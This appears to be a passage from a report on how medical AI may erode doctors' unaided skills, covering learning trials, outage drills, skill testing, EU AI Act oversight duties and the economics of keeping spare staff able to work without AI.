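Withholding AI from beginners is meant to prevent never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place. The most relevant trial suggests that withholding only the answers may be enough. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with ordinary access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students whose version gave hints but not solutions did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

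The students practised for only four sessions of 90 minutes, so the trial can't show the effects of a whole medical education with AI. It also didn't test the usual proposal, which is to ban AI for the first months or years of training and allow it later. Such a ban would slow trainees down while they are treating patients and delay their learning to use AI well. It may be unnecessary in colonoscopy, since the three young Polish doctors who trained with detection software did at least as well without the software as those who had trained without it.

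### Drills, second suppliers and tests

Outage drills teach staff where the forms are, whom to call and how slow the work becomes. An afternoon's drill once a year can reveal a missing procedure, but it is too little practice to maintain a diagnostic skill. In most drills, staff also know that the system is down. A hospital could rehearse a silent failure by putting wrong output into a training copy of the software and seeing how long staff take to notice.

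A second AI supplier protects a hospital against a dispute with the first and, if the two share little equipment, against most outages. It also improves the hospital's bargaining position. But the hospital has to pay for and test two systems, and staff who always have one of them available will lose the same skills as they would with a single supplier.

Tests of unassisted performance measure the skills that the other remedies are meant to protect. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, tells AAMC that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months. He suggests building AI tools that periodically test or coach their users.

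Such tests would measure a department's skill more reliably than one doctor's. A doctor who is right 80% of the time will usually score anywhere between 72 and 88 on 100 test cases by chance, so a five-point decline would be indistinguishable from luck. If 20 colleagues each read 100 different cases, chance would shift their average by less than two points, and the same decline would be detectable. The test takes each of them a few hours, and the department needs cases with reliable answers. Managers would also have to avoid punishing low scorers, because otherwise doctors will prepare for the test and learn little from it.

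### What hospitals and medical schools adopted in 2026

Hospitals have begun adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement (Diaz 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*). The US hospital group Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees (Dyrda 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). Eric Poon, who is responsible for health information at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and asked which skills doctors need to keep.

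Medical schools have gone further with their teaching, the AAMC reports. A committee at the University of Missouri reworked the curriculum to include AI while preserving critical thinking. Students there might have to work out which parts of an AI's answer are accurate and which are made up. Rohini Ganjoo at George Washington University sometimes makes her students solve problems with their laptops closed. In written guidance, Youngjin Cho at the University of Georgia tells students to think for themselves before checking the AI.

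These exercises are sensible, but none comes with a trial showing that the students later diagnose better without AI. Other new teaching covers how to use AI well. Stanford now requires AI training of all its medical students, according to WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025), and AAMC's *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* sets out what learners should know to use it safely. A doctor could meet such requirements and still not know how to work when the system goes down.

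Official advice has a similar gap. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, points out that pilots lost manual skills when autopilots arrived and urges hospitals to learn from aviation. It advises hospital leaders to check suppliers' claims, report AI-related errors and train staff to question AI output. But it does not advise them to test how well staff work without AI or to keep a fallback.

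### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

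These duties do not yet apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments have delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies and standards bodies more time to prepare, but in the meantime hospitals will build their routines around tools that don't have to meet the oversight rules.

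The duties themselves also require little. Being aware of automation bias doesn't protect people from it, and an LLM misled the doctors even after 20 hours of AI training. The right to stop a system is of little use to a hospital that can't do the work without it. A "competent" overseer arguably must be able to judge a case unaided, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test this. It mentions backup plans as an optional technical way to make a system robust, but it doesn't require hospitals to keep people and procedures that could take over.

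Other EU laws come closer. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires larger hospitals to plan how they will keep services running and recover from disasters. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. But a bank could comply by switching to another AI supplier, even if none of its employees could do the work without AI.

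A simple law could require any hospital that uses AI for an essential service to show once a year that it can provide a stated minimum of that service without the AI for a stated number of days. The demonstration matters because the people who could carry out a written plan may have left. Small hospitals would need help to comply, and some might put off adopting tools that would have saved lives. Lawmakers would therefore have to limit the requirement to services where an interruption is dangerous.

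### Who pays for spare people?

In a year without a long AI outage, keeping extra staff who can work without AI looks like a waste of money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital could pay €1 million a year to keep enough trained people to get safely through a long outage. The chance of such an outage is one in ten each year. Without the extra staff, it would do €20 million of harm, of which €5 million would fall on the hospital and the rest on patients and neighbouring hospitals.

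| | Average harm avoided per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital alone | €0.5 million | €1 million |
| Everyone, including the hospital | €2 million | €1 million |

The spare staff bring society benefits worth twice their cost, but the benefit to the hospital is only half their cost, so a manager who looks after the hospital's budget will not employ them. Making hospitals compensate patients would narrow the gap, but few patients could prove that the outage harmed them. Researchers found the deaths from ransomware attacks only by comparing thousands of records.

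Competition makes this worse. A rival that saves the €1 million can charge less or buy better equipment, and in nine years out of ten it will look better run. A hospital that trains people to work without AI may also lose them to an employer that paid nothing for their training. And each hospital can hope that its neighbours will take its patients in an emergency, but they can do so only if their own systems are still running.

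Hospitals could share a reserve team, but its size depends on whether their AI systems fail at the same time. Suppose each of ten hospitals needs ten extra people during an outage. Ten people are enough for all of them if their systems fail at different times, but they need 100 if they all use the same system and it fails. A hospital that chooses the most popular system therefore raises the cost of protecting everyone else without paying anything extra.

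AI suppliers also have little reason to pay for spare hospital staff, because contracts often limit their liability for outages. Governments could charge suppliers a levy that rises with the number of essential services that depend on their system. Public and private health insurers could also pay hospitals to stay prepared, as some countries pay power stations to stand ready for a shortage. Insurers should pay only for capacity that a hospital has demonstrated in a test. A rule requiring every hospital to keep spare staff would remove the competitive disadvantage of doing so. In each case patients would bear part of the cost, through taxes, premiums or prices, but the spare staff would also protect them.

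The money for spare staff might do more good elsewhere. If the outage in the example did only €8 million worth of harm, the staff would avoid an average of €0.8 million a year and would not be worth €1 million to anyone. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a framework from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society as stating that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". TechTarget also reports a prediction in *JAMA* that deskilling will help to widen the gap between doctors and AI. If that happens, the fallback will be much worse than the AI, and maintaining it will look even less attractive in years without an outage, although an outage would then do more harm.

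The case for paying to keep spare staff is strongest where people can't wait. If its software fails, a breast-screening programme can postpone appointments for a week, so it needs few spare readers. A hospital that treats strokes needs someone who can read a brain scan within minutes, even without the software.
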